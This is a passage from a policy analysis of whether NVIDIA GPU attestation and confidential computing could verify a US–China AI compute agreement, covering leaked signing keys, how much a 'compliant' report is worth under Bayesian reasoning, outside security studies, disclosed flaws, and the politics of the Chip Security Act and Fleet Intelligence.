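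Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018. But Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* explained that Microsoft still allowed drivers with certificates from before 29 July 2015, so that old devices would keep working. Someone also used a leaked NVIDIA certificate to sign a malicious driver that the security company Sophos later investigated. The certificate had been revoked by the time Sophos published *signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain*.

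These certificates were for Windows software, and a GPU does not use them to check its firmware or sign attestation reports. Neither NVIDIA's statement nor the group's list of stolen material mentions the keys that sign GPU firmware or certify devices. The theft also happened 17 months before NVIDIA offered early access to confidential computing on the H100. The theft is therefore not evidence that anyone can forge a GPU's report.

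It does show that outsiders have obtained some of NVIDIA's signing keys, and that a stolen key remains useful as long as machines accept its signatures. According to Nertney, the external root-of-trust chip on some NVIDIA boards also checks for revoked firmware. This could limit the damage from a stolen firmware key, but only after NVIDIA discovered the theft.

### Who would gain?

The same deception would serve different purposes depending on whose chips were under inspection.

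| NVIDIA's action | Case 1: China checks US chips | Case 2: the US checks Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| Lists different firmware as correct | US host hides forbidden work | US gains only if the Chinese host installs it |
| Hides a function in approved firmware | US host hides forbidden work | US could spy or switch off chips |
| Certifies a fake GPU or copies a key | US host invents clean reports | US invents evidence of a violation |
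| Signs a false NRAS verdict | US host passes a check it should fail | US obtains a "fail" to use against China |
| Alters the silicon | US host hides forbidden work | US could spy or switch off chips |

In case 1, the American host would help with the deception, for example by installing the false firmware. In case 2, a false "compliant" report would hurt the US, because the US would be deceiving itself. The Chinese host would also be wary, and could refuse firmware with an unfamiliar hash or disconnect the data centre from outside networks to make spying harder. Even in a disconnected data centre, a hidden function could still switch the chips off on a preset date.

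The Chinese host would have difficulty disproving a forged report of a violation. It could say that NVIDIA had kept a copy of the chip's key and used it to sign the report, but a guilty host could say the same. Other governments would have no technical way to tell whether the host was guilty. Even if the United States had caught a real violation and NVIDIA had destroyed every copy of the key, the United States could not prove that the copies had been destroyed, so China's denial would remain plausible.

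### The commercial case against cheating

Nobody has publicly shown a backdoor in an NVIDIA GPU, and NVIDIA denies that its chips contain any. If someone found one, customers would have reason to distrust the chips they had already bought, and foreign governments would have a strong argument for buying from another company. NVIDIA could lose a great deal of business, so it would have good reason to resist pressure from the US government, which would itself have to consider the damage to one of the country's most important companies.

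This argument is strongest against hidden functions and altered silicon, because NVIDIA would usually have to deceive all its customers at once. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that the company shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023. False firmware shipped on that scale would reach banks, universities and security researchers in many countries, and any of them might discover it. The employees who knew would also have to keep quiet for years.

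The argument is weaker when the deception involves only one data centre. A few employees could issue a false certificate or change an NRAS verdict without touching any other customer's machine. NVIDIA could also sign special firmware for a single host. The main risk to NVIDIA would be that a verifier might obtain the file, because its signature would be lasting proof that someone had used NVIDIA's key. The company could blame a thief, and the 2022 theft would make that excuse easier to believe.

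Commercial losses might also matter less to NVIDIA if the government gave the order, because the penalty for refusing could be worse than losing customers. In case 1, some of NVIDIA's largest customers might even benefit, since the American AI companies that wanted to exceed the cap would be using its chips.

### How much is a "compliant" report worth?

A verifier can combine these arguments with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability after new evidence. Let $p$ be the probability that the host is cheating, as the verifier sees it before the report arrives. Let $q$ be the chance that a cheating host would receive a "compliant" report. If honest hosts always receive one, then

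$$P(\text{cheating} \mid \text{compliant}) = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)}$$

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real country. They start from a 20 per cent chance of cheating ($p = 0.2$).

| Cheats who receive a "compliant" report | Chance of cheating after the report |
|---|---|
| All | 20% |
| Half | About 11% |
| One in a hundred | About 0.25% |

In the first row, the verifier learns nothing from the report. In the second, the calculation is $0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8)$, and the report removes a little under half of the suspicion. In the third, the report removes almost all of the suspicion.

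A cheating host could pass with NVIDIA's help or by defeating the chip's security alone. Say the verifier believes there is a 30 per cent chance that a cheat would have NVIDIA's help, and that a cheat with help always passes. Without help, the chip's security stops 99 cheats in every hundred. Then

$$q = 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.01 = 0.307$$

and the chance of cheating after a "compliant" report is about 7.1 per cent. If engineers made the chip's security perfect, the figure would fall only to 7.0 per cent. If the chance of NVIDIA's help fell from 30 to 3 per cent instead, it would drop to about 1 per cent. Collecting more reports would not solve the problem either, because a host with NVIDIA's help would pass every time.

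The result also depends on the verifier's initial suspicion. With a 7.1 per cent chance of cheating, the verifier would be more than 90 per cent confident that the host was complying, which is the level Baker and colleagues mention as possibly sufficient. A state that began with a 50 per cent suspicion and made the same assumptions about NVIDIA would still see a 23 per cent chance of cheating, and would need other evidence to reach that confidence.

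## What have outside researchers been able to check?

Independent research could supply some of that other evidence. If an outside team tested the chip's security and found it sound, a verifier would have less reason to worry about flaws, and perhaps about NVIDIA. In the most detailed public study, Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University examined the H100. They posted their paper in July 2025 and published it in 2026 at MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems.

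### How the IBM and Ohio State team worked

The team could not read the chip's firmware or watch it run. They studied what went into the chip and what came out, using several methods:

- They added recording code to NVIDIA's open kernel modules, so they could follow requests to each of the chip's processors.
- NVIDIA's closed CUDA driver uses OpenSSL, a public encryption library. The team substituted their own version, which recorded every time the driver encrypted or decrypted something.
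- They copied the memory that the virtual machine shares with the GPU, to see what a dishonest host would see.
- They used NVIDIA's patents to interpret functions that the traffic did not explain.

The patents are the weakest of these sources. Companies write patents to cover as many designs as possible, so a patent doesn't show which design NVIDIA built. The team called their conclusions "reasoned speculation" where they had no recorded traffic to work from. Their account of the traffic is therefore much more reliable than their account of the inside of the chip.

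The tests also covered a fairly narrow setup. The team assigned one H100 at a time to a virtual machine on a server with AMD processors and used two versions of NVIDIA's driver. They did not test Blackwell GPUs or the multi-GPU modes.

### What the host can still see

A GPU has many registers, small storage locations through which software reads the chip's status and changes its settings. In ordinary mode, the host's administrators can reach them through a 16-megabyte range of addresses. NVIDIA says confidential mode blocks access to most of them.

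The team tested this by acting as a dishonest host. Their program read the whole range four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, first in ordinary mode and then in confidential mode.

| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The block clearly has an effect, because about 333,000 fields returned a value in ordinary mode and over 99 per cent fewer did in confidential mode. But a zero could mean either that the chip is blocking the register or that no register exists at that address.

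The other 1,042 fields are harder to interpret. NVIDIA says that some registers must stay accessible so that the host can manage the GPU, but it hasn't published a list of what they do. Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain these fields and why the host needs them. The program only read the registers, so the results don't show which ones a host could change. If one of these fields controlled a hidden function, the scan would have found the field, but nobody outside NVIDIA could have distinguished it from one that reports, for example, the temperature.

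### Six routes between the virtual machine and the GPU

Data on its way to or from the GPU passes through memory that the host can read and alter. The team found six routes the data can take and checked whether the host could read anything useful or change anything undetected on each one.

| Route | What the team found protected | What the host could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | The contents of each command | See when commands pass, and possibly repeat, reorder or drop them |
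| Memory transfers through the GSP | The data | Estimate the size of a transfer from how long it takes |
| Reports of memory errors | The contents of each report | See that an error has occurred |
| Shared CPU and GPU memory | The data and most of the control information | Read and alter some queue information, though SEC2 should reject altered commands |
| Memory wiping | Commands, against tampering | Read the commands and alter the "finished" signals |
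| CUDA programs | Unknown | Unknown |

The most worrying result was that the driver encrypts each command to the GSP but not the markers that show which command comes next. By changing these markers, a host might be able to make the GSP skip a command or carry it out twice. Gu and colleagues say this may partly undermine the system's integrity, but they don't report a complete attack that uses it.

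The timing leak is smaller. The team recorded 4,394 memory transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host could therefore distinguish large transfers from small ones, but could not read their contents.

The team could judge five of the routes, but not the CUDA route, which matters most to customers because it carries their data, programs and model weights. They saw the CUDA driver fetch the right kinds of encryption keys, which suggests that it protects this material. But the code that decides what to encrypt is closed, so they could not confirm that the driver encrypts everything it should.

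None of these findings would let a host forge an attestation report or load its own firmware, and they matter less in a Texas data centre whose owner is also the customer. The skipped commands could matter more if NVIDIA later wrote firmware that logged jobs on the driver's command, because a host that could drop commands undetected might be able to keep a job out of the log.

The team reported all their security findings to NVIDIA before publishing, but the paper does not include a response from the company. They mainly recommend encrypting the exposed control information and hiding the timing differences.

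They also noticed that NVIDIA had already improved one route. Older drivers signed memory-wiping commands with the same key as other commands, while newer drivers have separate keys for wiping. Outsiders could see this change because it was in the open part of the driver, but a similar change inside the GSP's firmware would have been much harder to spot.

### The CENSUS evaluation

Customers usually deal with a whole cloud machine rather than a GPU alone. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the Athens-based security company CENSUS, examined whether a customer could check such a machine's CPU and GPU together. CENSUS had early access to Google Cloud machines that combined H100s with Intel processors using TDX.

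Intel's combined check did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS linked the two checks itself.

1. The customer sends a random number to a program in the virtual machine.
2. The program creates a new certificate. The CPU's signed report contains the random number and a hash of this certificate.
3. The customer checks the CPU's report, then opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the program is using the same certificate.
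4. The program checks the GPU through NRAS and returns NVIDIA's signed result over that connection.

The customer then knows that the GPU result came through the virtual machine it has just checked. As with Intel's combined check, the customer still has to trust the program to query the right GPU.

CENSUS concluded that attestation and isolation generally worked as intended. It also counted 44 keys in use between the driver and the GPU, the same number as Gu and colleagues. But it found that the GPU's report covers the firmware that the kernel driver loads and gives no assurance about the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere when the GPU and the virtual machine agree on their keys, so the verifier has to check the driver through the CPU's report or another safeguard in the virtual machine.

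CENSUS also criticised firmware whose source code is unpublished. Its example was a program supplied by Google that runs first in the virtual machine. Google helps customers confirm that they have the right file but does not publish the source. Without the source, CENSUS wrote, trust depends on "blind acceptance or significant reverse engineering". The same is true of NVIDIA's closed firmware.

CENSUS could check part of Intel's software more thoroughly. Intel publishes the source code of the program that signs its CPU reports, along with instructions for building it. CENSUS built the program and got the same hash as Intel's signed version, so it knew exactly which code that hash stood for. But Intel offered no equivalent for the TDX module, the software that isolates the virtual machines, so CENSUS couldn't tell which code the module's measurement stood for.

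CENSUS was also concerned about customers who accept the verdict of a vendor's online service without comparing it with the original report. During its tests, CENSUS found a bug in Intel's service and reported it to the company. The bug was not malicious, but a customer who relied only on the verdict would have had no protection from it. CENSUS also warned that Intel could sign an altered CPU report and the certificates would still be valid, though it thought this unlikely.

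CENSUS had the same access to the GPU as a customer. It could request reports, read the open code and use NVIDIA's online service, but it did not examine the GPU firmware's code. Its favourable conclusion therefore covers whether the checks work as NVIDIA and Intel describe them, and gives little information about what the approved firmware does.

### Weaknesses outside the GPU

Attestation also depends on the CPU, where researchers have found many more flaws than in NVIDIA's system. Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies of security flaws in AMD's and Intel's protected virtual machines. The CPU technologies are older and more researchers have studied them, which may partly explain the difference.

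Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a host's CPU can make a machine pass NVIDIA's attestation while its work runs without protection. Intel and AMD regard such attacks as outside what their products are meant to stop. But a state that hosts the chips has unrestricted physical access to the machines, so a verifier could rely on the attestation reports only if it also had evidence that nobody had tampered with them.

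### Flaws that NVIDIA has disclosed

NVIDIA publishes security bulletins when it fixes flaws in its products. On 30 September 2026 it disclosed 98 flaws in its GPU driver, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). NVIDIA rated 63 as high severity and 35 as medium. The flaws affected firmware and the parts of the driver that run inside the operating system's core. Some could let an attacker run code or alter data. Security NEXT does not say how many were in firmware or whether any were in the GPU System Processor (GSP).

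A long list of fixes shows that people are looking for flaws and that NVIDIA is repairing them, so it isn't necessarily a bad sign. But a GPU that started with one of the flawed versions in August could have passed attestation, because its firmware matched NVIDIA's values for that version.

Some disclosed flaws affected the servers that companies use for AI. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0141* (2025) describes one in the VBIOS of eight-GPU Hopper boards. A customer with access to a GPU could write to a register that should not have been writable, which could put the GPU in a bad state and make it unavailable. The flaw's severity score, 6.8 out of 10, is based on the assumption that it does not affect the secrecy or accuracy of data.

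The UAE Cyber Security Council warned of a more serious flaw in the same boards, with a severity score of 8.1. Someone who controlled the server's main management controller could take over the controller on the GPU board, then run code or tamper with data there. An outsider attacking a commercial cloud would first have to break into the main controller, but under a treaty the host owns it and would have that access from the start.

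NVIDIA's firmware for the DGX Spark desktop computer has also had flaws in very sensitive parts. The UAE Cyber Security Council lists a critical one that let privileged users reach protected areas of the chip. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another in the machine's system firmware, with a severity score of 8.2. NVIDIA credits an outside researcher, Alex Matrosov, with reporting it. These flaws show that NVIDIA has released firmware with serious mistakes and that at least one outsider could find such a mistake, but they are not evidence that the H100 has the same problems.

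NVIDIA's reporting rules leave less of a public record for its online services than for software that customers download. According to NVIDIA's *PSIRT Policies*, a flaw gets a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, if customers have to download a fix. If NVIDIA repairs a cloud service itself, the policy provides only for a mention on its acknowledgements page, though the company can decide case by case. If NRAS had wrongly approved some GPUs for a month, NVIDIA could fix the error without issuing a CVE number. A treaty verifier would need a stronger promise of disclosure, because it might have to recheck every verdict from that month.

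Flaws that do get a bulletin have become easier to track. Since October 2026, NVIDIA has published its bulletins on GitHub, including in machine-readable formats, so a verification agency could automatically compare the versions in its attestation reports with the latest list of flaws.

### Reporting a flaw to NVIDIA

NVIDIA has a public bug bounty program on the platform Intigriti, where it pays outsiders up to $15,000 for finding security flaws. The program covers only the CUDA Toolkit, which developers use to write programs for GPUs, and the Container Toolkit, which helps them package and run those programs. It does not cover GPU firmware.

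Researchers who find a firmware flaw can report it through a second programme, which covers all of NVIDIA's products but pays nothing. The table compares the two programmes.

| | Paid bounty | Unpaid programme |
|---|---|---|
| Covers GPU firmware | Not listed | Yes |
| Reward | $150 to $15,000 | None |
| Attacks that need physical access | Excluded | Excluded |
| Publishing the findings | Needs NVIDIA's consent | Needs NVIDIA's consent |
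| Who may not take part | People in countries under comprehensive sanctions or on sanctions lists | People in countries under US sanctions or on US restriction lists |

These rules are sensible for ordinary products but fit a treaty badly, because physical attacks would be among a verifier's main worries. Both programmes also exclude "man in the middle" attacks, in which someone intercepts traffic between two parties. Read literally, this exclusion would cover a dishonest host intercepting traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, which confidential computing is meant to resist. NVIDIA might make an exception, since Gu and colleagues studied that kind of attack and reported their results directly to the company's security team.

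The publication rules would cause more trouble for a rival state. A Chinese team that found a flaw through either programme would need permission from NVIDIA, an American company, before telling other governments about it. The unpaid programme also excludes people on US restriction lists, and those lists might include some of the experts the Chinese government would most want to use. Researchers can avoid these conditions by staying out of the programmes, but they would then work without NVIDIA's cooperation.

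Neither programme promises participants the firmware's source code. Even a state with excellent engineers and as many GPUs as it could buy would start from roughly the same position as Gu and colleagues.

### Accidental flaws and deliberate ones

Outside researchers are good at finding accidental flaws. Programmers don't try to hide their mistakes, so a test with unusual inputs has a fair chance of exposing one. NVIDIA also wants to know about its mistakes. When a researcher reports one, the company can release a fix, and the researcher can test it.

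Deliberate flaws can be harder to find than accidental ones, because their designer can plan for the tests. Suppose a hidden function in the firmware starts only when it receives one particular 64-bit number. A team trying a million numbers per second would need about 585,000 years to try all of the roughly $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possibilities.

China could not resolve its doubts about an odd register by asking NVIDIA, because NVIDIA would be the suspect. Even if NVIDIA removed a hidden function, it could add a better-hidden one in the next release. Gu and colleagues did not try to solve this problem, since they assumed that the chip itself was trustworthy.

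A clean result is still worth something, but its value depends on how likely the study was to find a hidden function. Let $h$ be the chance that there is one, as a state sees it before the study, and let $d$ be the chance that the study would find it. If the study finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{hidden function} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{h(1-d)}{1-hd}$$

Suppose the state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the chip has a hidden function. If the study had a 90 per cent chance of finding such a function, a clean result would lower the state's estimate to about 1.1 per cent. If the study had only a 5 per cent chance, the estimate would still be about 9.5 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but a study of the chip's traffic is probably closer to the 5 per cent case, because a hidden function that nobody has switched on need not produce any unusual traffic.

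## How have China and the United States treated NVIDIA's assurances?

Outside tests can't rule out a hidden function, so governments have had to decide how far to believe NVIDIA. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, made its doubts public on 31 July 2025, when it summoned the company over the H20 chip. The US government had blocked H20 sales to China in April and lifted the block about two weeks before the summons (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). NVIDIA expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s.

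### The H20 summons

China's cyberspace regulator told NVIDIA to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting materials. According to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator cited calls by some US lawmakers for tracking functions on exported chips. It also cited disclosures by unnamed American AI experts that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

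The first point is about a law that Congress might pass and the second is about what NVIDIA could build, so neither shows that the H20 had a backdoor. The statement, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), does not mention any test of an H20.

Geopolitechs attributes the regulator's action mainly to the American tracking proposals. The White House had just published an AI Action Plan that recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security had also warned that foreign manufacturers might control devices through hidden functions, and suggested using Chinese chips for the most confidential work.

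A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and the possible violations carried fines of at most 500,000 yuan for a company, a trivial sum for NVIDIA. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. After the American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. When Geopolitechs wrote, Chinese officials had not mentioned such a review for NVIDIA.

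That same day, NVIDIA publicly replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, and it published a longer reply in August. Neither reply included code, test results or an offer to let inspectors examine the firmware. NVIDIA may have given the regulator more in private, but that would not help any other government judge the chip.

The demand could look like ordinary caution to Beijing, since American politicians were openly asking for trackable chips. Washington could see it as a bargaining move in a trade dispute, or as a way to steer Chinese companies towards Chinese chips. The demand alone doesn't show which view is right, because NVIDIA could hardly have met it in full when no set of documents can prove that a chip contains nothing hidden.

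### "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware."

NVIDIA gave its longer answer in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, saying that its GPUs do not and should not have backdoors or kill switches. The "should not" was directed at American policymakers too, some of whom wanted chips that could be disabled remotely.

NVIDIA's main argument is that hackers and hostile states could also use a switch built into a chip for one government, because such a control works for anyone who learns how to operate it. Its example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted messages, but the government could obtain the keys through a system called key escrow. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and NVIDIA says the backdoor also undermined users' confidence.

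NVIDIA also distinguishes software that the user controls, such as a "find my phone" feature that an owner can switch on, from controls in the hardware. It compares a hardware kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

The post never mentions firmware, which fits neither category. Signed firmware differs from a switch in the silicon because NVIDIA can change it after selling the chip. It also differs from the optional software that NVIDIA recommends, since the owner can't read or rewrite it.

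The denial also describes NVIDIA's products only as they were in August 2025. Even if it was entirely true then, NVIDIA could have signed different firmware in September. A rival state would want to know who can use the signing keys and what NVIDIA would do if the US government ordered it to use them secretly, but the post doesn't address either question.

The Clipper Chip is an awkward example for NVIDIA, since its own GPUs also depend on keys that one organisation holds. The Clipper keys could be used to decrypt people's messages, while NVIDIA uses its signing keys to approve firmware and certify chips. But in both systems, outsiders have to trust whoever holds the keys.

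The denial is fairly weak evidence, because a company hiding a backdoor under a secret order would probably publish the same denial. But it makes any later discovery of a backdoor more embarrassing, which gives NVIDIA another reason to resist such an order. It also publicly commits NVIDIA to opposing some proposed treaty tools, such as offline licensing, which NVIDIA would presumably call a kill switch.

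### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act worried the Chinese regulator. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the bill in May 2025. It would require high-end chips to have security mechanisms that could detect smuggling. Reuters reported that year that NVIDIA had publicly claimed it could not track its products after selling them.

A few days after the H20 summons, a senior US official said there was discussion about software or physical changes that could help locate chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). To a Chinese official, this would have looked like confirmation of the regulator's concerns.

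The chip industry opposed the bill. *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026), from the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, objected to requiring "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". It also warned that rushed legislation could damage global trust in American chips. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* similarly argued that compulsory tracking would create the impression of deeper US government control over American AI technology.

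CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that defends the bill, replied that the check would only confirm a chip's approximate region. It added that NVIDIA already collects more revealing data about its customers, such as how much power each GPU uses. That answer is reasonable for an American cloud company, which mostly wants to know what the law requires. A Chinese host would also want to confirm that the chip did nothing beyond what the law required, which it could not do if closed firmware carried out the check.

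The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill despite the objections, by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In July, reports emerged that senators would add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, with two other measures aimed at China.

Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors of the three bills needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Politico report of 3 December that he had signalled support for the bills for the first time. On 4 December the Chip Security Act was still not law, but congressional leaders expected to release the defence package within days.

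According to Faisal, the bill would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking exported AI chips, either by location or by monitoring inventories, so it could become law without changing any firmware. One option is to inspect the buildings, another is for companies to attest where their chips are, and the strictest is for chips to send location signals. "Attest" here presumably means a company's own statement, not a signed report from the chip.

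### What NVIDIA told Foster

In a November 2026 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the bill's measures (summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, but he recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this.

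Foster co-sponsored the bill and has an interest in showing that it is practical, so there is reason for some caution about his account. But it is plausible, because by then NVIDIA had released a tool that could estimate where chips were. The industry association and NVIDIA could also have been talking about different things when the association said "potentially infeasible" and NVIDIA privately said "of course", since adding a location check to one company's newest chips is much easier than requiring on-chip mechanisms across a whole industry.

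If Foster is right, US lawmakers have reason to discount the industry's technical objections, and the Chinese government has reason to discount NVIDIA's public statements about what its chips can't do. The Chinese regulator's claim that tracking technology was mature would also look stronger than it did in July 2025. Foster's account doesn't support the regulator's other claim, about remote shutdown, and NVIDIA's ability to build a tracking function doesn't show that it hid one in the H20.

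Foster also said that in the new year he would introduce a stricter bill requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. If the chips themselves enforced those licences, they would contain the kind of control that NVIDIA said in 2025 its GPUs should never have.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

NVIDIA's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, already uses attestation to help enforce a government's rules. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had been demonstrating the location feature privately for months. That month, NVIDIA described the software as an opt-in GPU monitoring service that customers would install themselves. It became generally available in 2026.

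1. The operator of a data centre installs a small program, called an agent, on its servers.
2. The agent collects data such as power use, temperature and errors, and sends them to NVIDIA's cloud service.
3. On supported chips, the service checks the GPU's firmware with NRAS and NVIDIA's reference values.
4. It estimates the country or region from the time that messages take to travel between the GPU and NVIDIA's servers.
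5. The operator views the results on a dashboard that NVIDIA hosts, and can use them as records for an audit.

The timing can show that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, because a congested network could also delay the reply. The check also works only if the reply must come from the chip. If the agent could answer without the GPU, a smuggler could leave a server running the agent in Malaysia and move the GPUs to Shenzhen. Attestation could prevent this if the GPU signed each timed reply with its own key.

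According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide, attestation in Fleet Intelligence supports only Blackwell and newer GPUs, though Hopper GPUs can use the tool without attestation. The guide also says that attestation applies to systems that are not in confidential mode. Under an AI agreement, a host could therefore no longer cite having confidential mode off as a reason for sending no reports.

NVIDIA published the agent's source code on GitHub, so operators can audit the data it collects, as Converge Digest noted. This is an improvement on closed software because operators can check what data leaves their site. But the code doesn't show what NVIDIA does with the data afterwards, and the firmware that produces the chip's report is still closed.

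NVIDIA also says the tool only monitors GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* concluded that NVIDIA could not use the tool to switch off smuggled chips, but could probably use its data to work out how they reached China.

### From opt-in to compulsory

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", the newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs, to use Fleet Intelligence. It had presented the service as opt-in less than a year earlier. NVIDIA said the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips are still there.

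The announcement came the day before three days of congressional hearings on how NVIDIA's advanced chips had reached China. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the changes departed from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls. Days later, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

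Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Coverage will probably grow quickly now that some customers must use it. One NVIDIA partner with business in Malaysia said his company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

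The requirement weakens an argument NVIDIA made in August 2025, when it contrasted hardware kill switches with software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent. A neocloud in Singapore will know about the agent but can't refuse it and remain within NVIDIA's rules. NVIDIA didn't break a promise, because it never said the tool would stay optional. But the change shows that a feature can go from voluntary to compulsory within a year, under political pressure and without a new law requiring it.

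The same features could reassure one government and worry the other.

| Feature | How it might look from Washington | How it might look from Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's servers time the replies | The operator can't choose the result | NVIDIA could report a false location |
| NRAS checks the firmware | The operator can't approve its own chips | NVIDIA approves its own firmware |
| The agent is open source | Foreign companies have less reason to object | Engineers can check what data it sends |
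| NVIDIA says it can't switch chips off | Smuggled chips keep running | Reassuring, if the firmware can't either |
| BIS can use the records in audits | Useful evidence of smuggling | An American agency learns where the chips are |

In the same announcement, NVIDIA created the post of vice president for global intelligence and national security, reporting to Huang. NVIDIA says the new team has "deep experience from prior government positions" and will work with people in the US intelligence and national security community. Martin adds that the team will assess the national security risk of NVIDIA's products, services and customers.

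NVIDIA now has a senior executive whose job includes contact with intelligence agencies. From the US point of view, this is a sensible response to smuggling, since the government knows things about suspicious buyers that a company doesn't. But it may be the most damaging fact in the announcement for China, because NVIDIA had spent 2025 arguing that its chips were free of government control. Such contact is not evidence that anyone has altered the firmware, but a Chinese official estimating the chance that NVIDIA would help the US government would reasonably raise the estimate.

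Fleet Intelligence most resembles the case where the United States checks chips in a rival state. Washington can accept the results because it has little reason to fear that NVIDIA would deceive its own government to protect a smuggler. But NVIDIA profits from selling more chips, so BIS still needs audits and site visits. The tool provides no evidence that a foreign government would accept NVIDIA's assurances about chips in Texas.

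### Chinese companies already use the reports

Chinese companies have used NVIDIA's attestation despite Chinese distrust of NVIDIA. Alibaba Cloud's *Build a heterogeneous confidential computing environment*, a guide updated in March 2026, explains how to rent protected machines in Beijing with one or eight NVIDIA GPUs and how to check the GPUs before using them. The sample results end with a successful attestation.

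The eight-GPU machines use Protected PCIe, and the check covers four NVLink switches as well as the GPUs. The log doesn't include the GPU model, but the VBIOS version begins with the same numbers as NVIDIA's Hopper versions. At least some Hopper servers in China can therefore attest eight GPUs together, although this doesn't show whether servers with H20 or H800 GPUs can.

Alibaba has also reduced its customers' direct dependence on NVIDIA's online services. Customers install the local verifier from Alibaba's own storage and run it instead of NRAS. The log also contains a reference to "aliyun's OCSP service" (Aliyun is Alibaba Cloud's Chinese name), so revocation requests go to Alibaba first. As a result, NVIDIA may learn less about which customer is checking which GPU.

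When the software uses Alibaba's revocation service, it turns off the nonce in its requests, so a customer has one less way to recognise an old response. Alibaba also supplies the verification software, even though it is the untrusted host. A cautious customer could get the verifier elsewhere and contact NVIDIA directly.

The guide shows that the reports work in China and that Alibaba considers them good enough to sell to customers. This is evidence of commercial trust, and it should make a technical agreement easier because Chinese engineers already know the system. But Alibaba's customers use the reports to protect their data from Alibaba. The guide tells them to compare the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values, which protects them only if NVIDIA is honest. A Chinese military laboratory might reject the same machine, and the Ministry of State Security's advice about confidential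 work suggests it should.

### What China's purchases show

The Chinese embassy in Washington condemned the three export bills in July 2026, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Its spokesperson complained of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains and told the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling" Chinese companies. Beijing would have little reason to mind losing access to NVIDIA chips if it believed that every one had a backdoor. However, the bills also covered chipmaking equipment, so the statement isn't a simple request for more GPUs.

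The two positions are compatible, because China could want American chips for ordinary commercial work but reject compulsory tracking and keep foreign hardware out of its most sensitive systems. It would then be objecting to particular uses and conditions rather than to NVIDIA chips in general.

Sales figures are weak evidence of trust in NVIDIA, because American rules also limit sales. The Trump administration allowed sales of the H200, a more powerful Hopper chip than the H20, but licensed chips were still not reaching China in September 2026. Faisal reported in December that NVIDIA had stopped selling licensed H200s. The company had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the previous quarter. Chinese buyers were still willing to buy some NVIDIA products. Sales of the better ones could have fallen because of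 distrust, pressure to buy Chinese chips, American restrictions or a mixture of these.

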